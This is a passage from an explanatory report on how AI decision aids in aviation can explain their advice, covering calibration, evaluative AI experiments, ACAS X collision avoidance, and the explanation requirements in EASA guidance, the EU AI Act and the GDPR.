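An operator can use a confidence figure to judge how sure the system is only if the figure is calibrated, meaning that the system is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose a network makes 200 recommendations with 90% confidence. If it is calibrated, about 180 of them will be right. If only 150 (75%) are right, the network is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

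A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps according to the number of cases in each group:

(200/300) × |0.90 - 0.75| + (100/300) × |0.60 - 0.60| = 0.10

Confidence figures can have a low calibration error without being useful. A network that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every recommendation is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use that figure to decide which recommendations to doubt.

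Calibration can also fail on new kinds of data. Ovadia and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), partly with images that were increasingly blurred or otherwise corrupted. The networks' accuracy and calibration generally got worse, even after the researchers had used ordinary images to adjust the confidence figures. Combinations of several separately trained networks held up best. Those networks are old, but a calibration measurement still applies only to the kind of data used to make it.

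An overall accuracy figure can hide overconfidence in rare conditions. Suppose a network reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time in ordinary weather but only 60% in heavy snow. If heavy snow affects 5% of flights, the network will be right 88.5% of the time overall. A dispatcher who sees only that overall figure has no reason to be more careful in snow.

Developers can add a separate warning for inputs unlike the training data. One method measures how far a new case is from the training cases. Another trains several networks and warns the operator when they disagree. If ten networks usually rate Cheyenne between 0.58 and 0.62 but today's ratings range from 0.2 to 0.8, today's case is probably unusual.

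Such warnings can be mostly false alarms even when the detector is good. If 1 case in 100 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, 10,000 cases will produce 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Operators who find that about 85% of warnings are false may start to ignore them. Detectors also miss things that look obvious to people. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained on photos of animals and vehicles to estimate how typical an image is rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the training photos.

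A factor that isn't among the inputs also can't trigger a warning. In the Hanover case, the weather, fuel and runway data could all have looked familiar.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In another approach, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the operator proposes an option and the system gives evidence for and against it, usually without recommending anything. A dispatcher could ask for the case against Cheyenne and then the case for Denver. Evaluative AI would compare any two airports the dispatcher named, whereas an ordinary contrastive explanation of "why Cheyenne and not Denver?" justifies the system's choice.

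Miller argues that this suits how experts decide. They use intuition to narrow the options, then look for evidence, and good decision-makers also look for evidence against the option they prefer. The system can still remove unlikely options. Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible conditions and lets the doctor examine the evidence on each. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

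Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version with 302 online participants who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system measured each piece of evidence as:

weight of evidence = log(P(feature if the hypothesis is true) / P(feature if it is false))

For example, if 60% of high-priced houses and 15% of other houses have excellent construction, that feature has a weight of log(4), or about 1.39, in favor of a high price. If 10% of high-priced houses and 40% of the others are very old, being very old has a weight of -1.39. A house with both features would have equally strong evidence for and against a high price.

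| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden recommendation | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities people gave and what was true. The evaluative design, which gave evidence on all three prices, produced significantly better scores than either alternative and took no longer. But Le and colleagues chose questions so that the model was wrong on half of them, which favors any design that makes people follow the model less. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, the evaluative design would cause more reliance errors overall than recommendations once the model was right more than about 76% of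 the time.

A second experiment found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people to estimate the probability that someone earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about them. Those in the evaluative group had to click to see the evidence for and against. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people who worked alone and 0.17 for people who saw only the model's recommendation, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only 63% of the evaluative group opened all the evidence in every round.

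Overall accuracy can also hide a change in how much evidence people demand. Suppose one person accepts 69% of true claims and 7% of false ones, while another accepts 93% of true claims and 31% of false ones. If half of the claims are true, both are right 81% of the time. Signal detection theory separates their ability to tell true from false from their threshold for accepting a claim:

ability = Z(H) - Z(F)

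threshold = -0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of true claims accepted, F is the share of false claims accepted, and Z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Both people have an ability of 2, but one has a threshold of 0.5 and the other has a threshold of -0.5.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures with 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Simulated AI assistance, based on GPT-4's answers, was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was similar in all groups, but people who saw recommendations had significantly lower thresholds than people without AI, especially if the recommendations came with explanations. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation did not have significantly lower thresholds, but they took about 49 seconds per decision, compared with 29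 for those who saw only a recommendation. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their participants were lay people with varying knowledge of the task, so the finding may not apply to dispatchers.

A design similar to evaluative AI had mixed results with pilots. One version of Zhang and colleagues' assistant made no recommendations but continuously highlighted possible problems at nearby airports. Four of its eight users chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with six of the eight who received recommendations, but the groups were too small to show whether the difference was real. The assistant also marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and other airports in red, and some pilots found this hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

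### Can a network supply the evidence?

These experiments don't show whether evaluative AI would work with a neural network. Le and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the weights of the evidence, so the displayed weights were part of its calculation. Kornowicz used logistic regression, another simple additive model. The pilots' assistant used a hand-tuned weighted sum. Miller expects existing explanation methods to supply much of the evidence, but for a neural network those methods can misrepresent how it reached its output.

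How much this matters depends on what the display claims. An operator can check "Cheyenne's runway is 9,000 feet long and you need 7,000" regardless of how the system found it, because it is a fact about the world. "Medical care counts strongly in Cheyenne's favor" may instead be a claim about the network, in which case it has all the problems of an attribution score. The choice of facts can also mislead. If a network selects five true facts to display but leaves out the traffic at Hanover, the case for Hanover will look better than it is.

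Evidence that accurately reflects a model can also mislead people when the model is wrong. On one of Le and colleagues' questions, all the evidence favored a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

### When there is no time to ask

Pilots of two aircraft on a collision course may have less than a minute to respond. Airliners carry collision avoidance systems that first issue a traffic advisory, which helps the crew look for the other aircraft and prepare. If the danger grows, the system issues a resolution advisory telling the pilot to climb, descend or otherwise adjust vertical speed. According to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013), the older system, TCAS, has substantially reduced the risk of collision, but its logic is difficult to modify.

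Its successor, ACAS X, uses tables that a computer optimized in advance. Each entry covers a possible state, such as a certain difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds and the time left before they meet. The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach:

cost(state, advisory) = cost of the advisory + Σ [P(next state) × lowest cost from that state]

Suppose a collision costs 10,000 points and an advisory costs 100, because needless alerts disrupt flights and annoy pilots. For two possible states, the choices might be:

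| | Wait | Tell the pilot to climb |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 3% × 10,000 = 300 | 100 + 0.2% × 10,000 = 120 |
| State B | 0.5% × 10,000 = 50 | 100 + 0.05% × 10,000 = 105 |

Climbing is better in state A, and waiting is better in state B. In a state a few seconds earlier, there is a 10% chance of reaching state A and otherwise no danger. The expected penalty for waiting is 10% × 120 = 12, much lower than the penalty for an immediate advisory, so the system waits.

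Sensors are imperfect, so the system may be unable to identify the current state. If state A has a probability of 60% and state B 40%, the average penalty is 200 for waiting and 114 for climbing, so the system tells the pilot to climb.

This calculation could explain, in terms of costs and probabilities, why to climb rather than wait. ACAS X therefore has the structure for a rationale, but it omits the exchange because there is no time for it. Lack of time was the NASA group's other exception to its pattern.

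Debating an advisory would also be dangerous because the two aircraft's advisories depend on each other. If both have a suitable system, one may tell its pilot to climb while the other tells its pilot to descend. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, warns in a letter that maneuvering opposite to an advisory may bring the aircraft closer together. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* therefore requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

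The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on July 1, 2002, showed what can happen when pilots have no common rule for handling conflicting instructions. A controller told the crew of a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb, while the TCAS on a DHL Boeing 757 issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. According to FlightGlobal, the accident made clear that countries were giving pilots different advice about which instruction took priority.

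A rationale for the climb probably would not have helped much in the seconds available. The crew needed to know beforehand that advisories are coordinated, which meant that if they were told to climb, the other aircraft was probably being told not to climb. Crews can learn this once in training and apply it in all future encounters.

Testing is the other substitute for a rationale. Engineers simulate aircraft encounters using models based on radar recordings. Early models used fewer than 2,000 recorded encounters, while a later one used more than 427,000 (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing center MGHPCC, reports billions of hours of virtual test flights.

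Mathematical proof can cover some cases that simulation misses. Researchers compressed the lookup table for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for large drones, into a set of neural networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues used the program Reluplex to check properties of these networks, such as whether they could report no conflict when another aircraft was approaching from directly ahead. Such a proof covers every input within a stated range, but it doesn't explain why a network gave a particular advisory.

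Pilots still make mistakes, so a command they cannot question needs wording that is very hard to misunderstand. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) warned that wrong responses seriously reduce the safety benefits of ACAS, and the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* attributes several early problems to poor crew training. The aviation journalist David Learmount describes an Airbus A319 whose pilot heard "adjust vertical speed" while climbing and climbed much faster, nearly causing a collision. TCAS version 7.1 replaced that instruction with "level off". It has been mandatory in Europe since December 2015, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*.

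### Discussing the decision beforehand

Plays, the prepared plans in NASA's later planner, let operators settle some questions before an event. In the NASA group's car navigation example, a driver might let the system change freeways to save five minutes, but require both a ten-minute saving and the driver's permission before it uses surface streets. The driver can think about these conditions at home and reuse them on every commute.

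NASA's ground station had 13 plays for different events. Each play displayed a checklist with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue. The operator still had to carry out any recommendation.

Plays could also limit what a neural network decides. An airline might agree in advance to consider a network's top-rated airport only if ordinary software confirms that the runway is long enough, the weather is acceptable and the aircraft will arrive with enough fuel. These checks answer some "what if?" questions ahead of time, but they don't explain how the network ranks the airports that pass.

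Advance planning works only if the event resembles the one planned for. Zhang and colleagues found that several pilots with continuous support had already chosen an airport for a very urgent emergency, and used that plan when a passenger had a heart attack. The same preparation was of little use when Hamburg airport closed, because most pilots had prepared to land quickly but needed a suitable airport near their destination. A system that uses plays needs to let the operator abandon one quickly.

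### Is a good record enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that demonstrated reliability can justify relying on a system that nobody can explain. He takes his examples from medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They had good reason to, because they could observe its effects. Theories about how a treatment works have often been wrong, so a plausible explanation can be worse evidence than a careful trial. London therefore wants regulators to limit AI systems to the specific tasks on which tests have shown them to be reliable.

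Critics reply that tests cannot cover every situation. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives the example of a vision system that is 90% accurate overall but fails every time in poor visibility. This could happen if visibility was poor in 10% of the tests and the system made no errors in the rest.

A large number of tests doesn't remove the problem. If a system gives good advice in all 3,000 randomly chosen cases, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 such cases. That confidence doesn't extend to a type of emergency that never appeared in the tests.

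Reliability is especially hard to demonstrate for diversions. A collision avoidance system has a clear test of success, and engineers can simulate enormous numbers of encounters. But Zhang and colleagues note that most diversion decisions have no inherently right or wrong answer. Four pilots who helped design their heart-attack scenario preferred airports in Europe to Casablanca, yet 31 of the 32 pilots in the study chose Casablanca. Before an airline can claim that its neural network is 95% reliable, it has to decide what counts as a good diversion, and dispatchers may disagree.

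London's argument is persuasive for narrow tasks with measurable results, but much weaker for advice that depends on contested priorities or on facts outside the system's data. A rationale wouldn't guarantee success in unforeseen cases, but it could help an operator notice that the system had left out something important.

### When each design is defensible

| Design | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Changing inputs and asking again | The operator has time for several queries, the inputs have familiar names, and the display keeps a record of what the operator changed |
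| Checking other data | The second source is independent, and the operator knows what the system leaves out |
| Confidence and warnings | Developers can compare advice with outcomes, they measure calibration separately for different conditions, and the operator has a fallback |
| Evaluative AI | An accountable expert has time to compare options and can verify the evidence |
| Plays | The event is foreseeable, operators understand the priorities, and they can cancel the play |
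| Immediate commands | Success is measurable, tests cover the intended conditions, delay is more dangerous than rare errors, and everyone trains to respond in the same way |

A neural network that recommends diversions would not meet the conditions for issuing immediate commands. An airline could still justify using it for advice if ordinary software enforced the hard limits, dispatchers could test changes and check the main facts, and they had time to choose another airport without its help.

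## What explanations do aviation regulators and European law require?

In Europe, the most detailed demands for explanations come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs and drafts technical rules for aviation. Its main text on the subject is a March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. The paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

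### Explanations for engineers and for operators

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. "Development and post-operations" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need to know how inputs affect outputs, where the model stops working and whether it is biased. Operational explainability is for the people who use the system, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. They need to understand its recommendations and anticipate what it will do.

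For the first group, the company seeking approval (the applicant) can explain either the whole model or a single output. EASA's examples of methods for explaining a single output include heat maps and local approximations, the approach LIME takes. EASA allows applicants to reuse these methods in explanations for operators.

The applicant must also record enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. If a diversion to Cheyenne went wrong, investigators could then rerun the same network with a different medical score.

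### What operators should get

The applicant has to work out what explanation the user needs for each relevant output. It must be clear, and the user must be able to judge from it whether the recommendation is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of content, which could look like this for a diversion:

| Suggested content | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a sick passenger to treatment quickly and safely |
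| Training background | The system learned from diversions in which the nearest hospital was usually open |
| Reasoning | Medical care counted for more than arrival time |
| Circumstances considered | The weather, the runways and the distance to each trauma center |
| Trade-offs | Cheyenne takes longer to reach than Denver |
| Data sources | The weather comes from a report issued 20 minutes ago |

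None of these is required. The reasoning could include how much each factor counted, which would have to be estimated for a neural network.

The right amount of detail depends on the situation and the user. EASA wants short explanations when time is critical and allows longer ones when the workload is low. Users should be able to ask for more detail and, if the system has a setting for it, adjust the level. A novice may need more detail than an expert. EASA also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, which is risky if the trust is misplaced.

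The timing of an explanation also matters. If a system can lower the landing gear, for example, it should inform the crew beforehand, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterwards. Some of the explanation can also come before the flight, in training, because pilots who know how a system works can interpret its behavior themselves. EASA calls this "latent explainability".

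The demand for explanations depends on how much the system does:

| Level | Role of the AI | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Enough to use the advice in a decision |
| 2A | Carries out agreed tasks to help with the user's goal | Enough to cooperate, plus feedback on what the system decides and does |
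| 2B | Works with the user toward a shared goal | Enough to negotiate and argue |
| 3A | Acts by itself, though a person can override it | Enough to decide when to override it |
| 3B | Acts without a user | None, because there is no user |

EASA gives an assistant that finds the best diversion as an example of Level 1B. Such a system has to explain its advice but doesn't have to debate it with the user. At Level 2B, a system must be able to propose a better plan with reasons, accept a rejection, and take the user's arguments into account. These requirements are close to NASA's bi-directional communication. So a network that only rates airports could be acceptable as an assistant even if it could not take part in the exchange that Lachter and colleagues had in mind.

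### Does the explanation have to be faithful?

The concept paper suggests that explanations should be faithful, but does not clearly require it. EASA's definition of explainability requires "reliable" information about how the system produces its results, and Objective EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. However, EASA does not specify whether a valid explanation must match the network's calculation or only lead the user to a sound judgment. It also suggests no way to comply with this objective, although it does for most of the other objectives for operators.

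One British project shows how much room this leaves. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) covers AI agents that control simulated air traffic over the UK. The agents' plans appear as the flight information strips that controllers already use, and people judge whether the explanations are valid by assessing the agents' planning. Controllers can judge whether a plan is sensible and whether an agent sticks to it. But they can't tell from the strips why the agent chose that plan, so this test could pass a plausible but false explanation.

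EASA also limits where AI can be used, however good its explanations are. It will initially reject components that use supervised learning, in which a system learns from labeled examples, at the two most critical assurance levels for aircraft systems. It will initially accept unsupervised learning only at a low level of criticality. EASA set these limits because of a lack of experience and of accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives.

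### The draft rules of 2025 and 2026

EASA began turning its guidance into rules on November 10, 2025, with a draft called NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, the draft contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. It sets out a general framework, which a second draft is to connect to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

The draft keeps operational explainability and adds stricter limits. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that certified systems may not keep learning in operation. Developers would have to retrain them separately and document each update. This would help with explanations because a rule extracted from a network, or a name given to one of its features, would stay valid until the next approved update.

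The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track how they process inputs and reach decisions. A neural network with post-hoc explanations would probably fail that standard, unless a good record of its inputs and outputs counted as tracking.

The 2024 version of the concept paper covers only machine learning, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary genetic algorithm that plans routes. The next version, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI. The guidance may also come to cover genetic algorithms. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "search and optimisation methods", which include genetic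 algorithms, among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that need guidance.

None of this was final in September 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses or the second draft. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) described the required level of explanation only as "fit for the safety and operational context".

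### The United States and Britain

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no comparable list of explanation objectives in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It plans to work out in specific projects what evidence of safety it needs, then develop broader standards. The FAA also wants to avoid personifying AI and prefers to treat it as a tool for which people remain responsible. This fits poorly with NASA's idea of automation as a teammate, although a tool can still display the reasons for its advice.

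An older regulation for the flight decks of large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1302, gives American pilots some protection. It requires that information for the crew be clear, and that equipment behave predictably and let the crew intervene. A network could meet these requirements without giving any reasons. It is an open question whether its behavior counts as predictable when nobody can state the rule it follows.

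Britain's approach is closer to EASA's. In a special condition for systems based on machine learning, the UK CAA finds the current specifications for small aircraft inadequate and draws on EASA's framework, including its material on explainability.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Three of its articles deal with explanations:

- Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The deployer is the organization that uses the system, so here it would be the airline and not the dispatcher. The provider also has to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output.
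- Article 14 protects the people who oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override it.
- Article 86 is for people affected by a decision. If it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

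Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions available interpretation tools, so the legislators evidently expected some systems to need them. The Act doesn't specify how transparent a system must be or how accurate such a tool must be.

An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

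Certified aircraft mostly fall outside these duties. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in products covered by certain transport laws, including the EU's main aviation regulation, from nearly all of the AI Act. The Act's annex entry for aviation refers to unmanned aircraft, so it is somewhat unclear how crewed aircraft fit in, but Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to either kind of aircraft.

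The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems reach aviation indirectly. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes certain aviation rules, a wording that leaves the Commission considerable freedom. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to that article. As adopted in 2024, Article 108 covered rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones, but not flight operations, where a dispatcher's software would normally belong. EASA hopes to extend its framework to other areas later.

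Article 86 does not apply to aviation this way, because the Commission doesn't have to take it into account. It applies only to uses listed in Annex III, which covers evaluating employees but not choosing an airport. Dispatchers could therefore have a right to an explanation if an AI system helped decide their promotion, but not if it advised them to divert a flight to Cheyenne.

### A refused phone contract

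The EU's Court of Justice gave its most detailed ruling on explanations in a case about a phone contract. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found CK's credit insufficient. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had run the check, how it had reached this result.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled (C-203/22) that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand.

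Handing over a complex formula is therefore not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The Court reasoned that people need the explanation to use their other rights, including giving their point of view and contesting the decision, which they can't do if they can't follow the explanation.

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the two-unit network from earlier, relu(T) - relu(T - M), where T is now payment history and M is income, and rejects anyone below 0.5. An applicant with T = 0.8 and M = 0.4 scores 0.4 and is rejected. The formula is a perfectly faithful explanation, but most applicants would learn little from it. The lender could instead explain that it uses the lower of the two scores, and that an income score of 0.5 would have been enough. This explanation is just as faithful, and the applicant can use it to check the income figure and dispute the rule.

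The Court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result could be sufficiently clear, which is a counterfactual explanation. Trade secrets do not automatically override the right. If the company claims some of the information is secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

This right belongs to people whose personal data is used in an automated decision that significantly affects them. It doesn't help a dispatcher who wants to question a recommendation. But the phrase "actually applied" requires faithful explanations more clearly than anything in the AI Act or EASA's guidance, and courts might interpret the "meaningful" explanations in Article 86 similarly. Courts have not yet decided whether an explanation that only approximates a large network's calculation would satisfy the GDPR.

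### Could a neural network comply?

None of these rules excludes neural networks as such. The answers below are therefore readings of the texts and not settled law.

| Rule | Who can expect an explanation | Must it be faithful? | Could a network with post-hoc explanations comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, development and investigation | Engineers, authorities and investigators | In effect, because they use it to find errors | Yes, with thorough testing and records |
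| EASA guidance, operation | Pilots, controllers and other users | It must be valid, which EASA doesn't define | Probably, at the less critical levels |
| 14 CFR 25.1302 | Flight crew, who must get clear information | The rule requires no reasons | Probably, if its behavior is predictable |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | The deployer must be able to interpret the output | Probably, if the instructions cover the limits of the explanations |
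| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | They must be able to interpret the output correctly | Probably, unless the explanations mislead them |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions | It must be clear and meaningful; accuracy is implied at most | Probably |
| GDPR after C-203/22 | People whose data led to an automated decision | Yes | Only if the explanation matches what the network did |

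How well a system meets EASA's requirement that users be able to judge the advice depends largely on which explanation the supplier chooses. The equal Shapley values for Cheyenne would do badly, because they wrongly suggest that a better hospital would raise its rating. A display that stated how far the medical score could fall before it affected the rating would do better.
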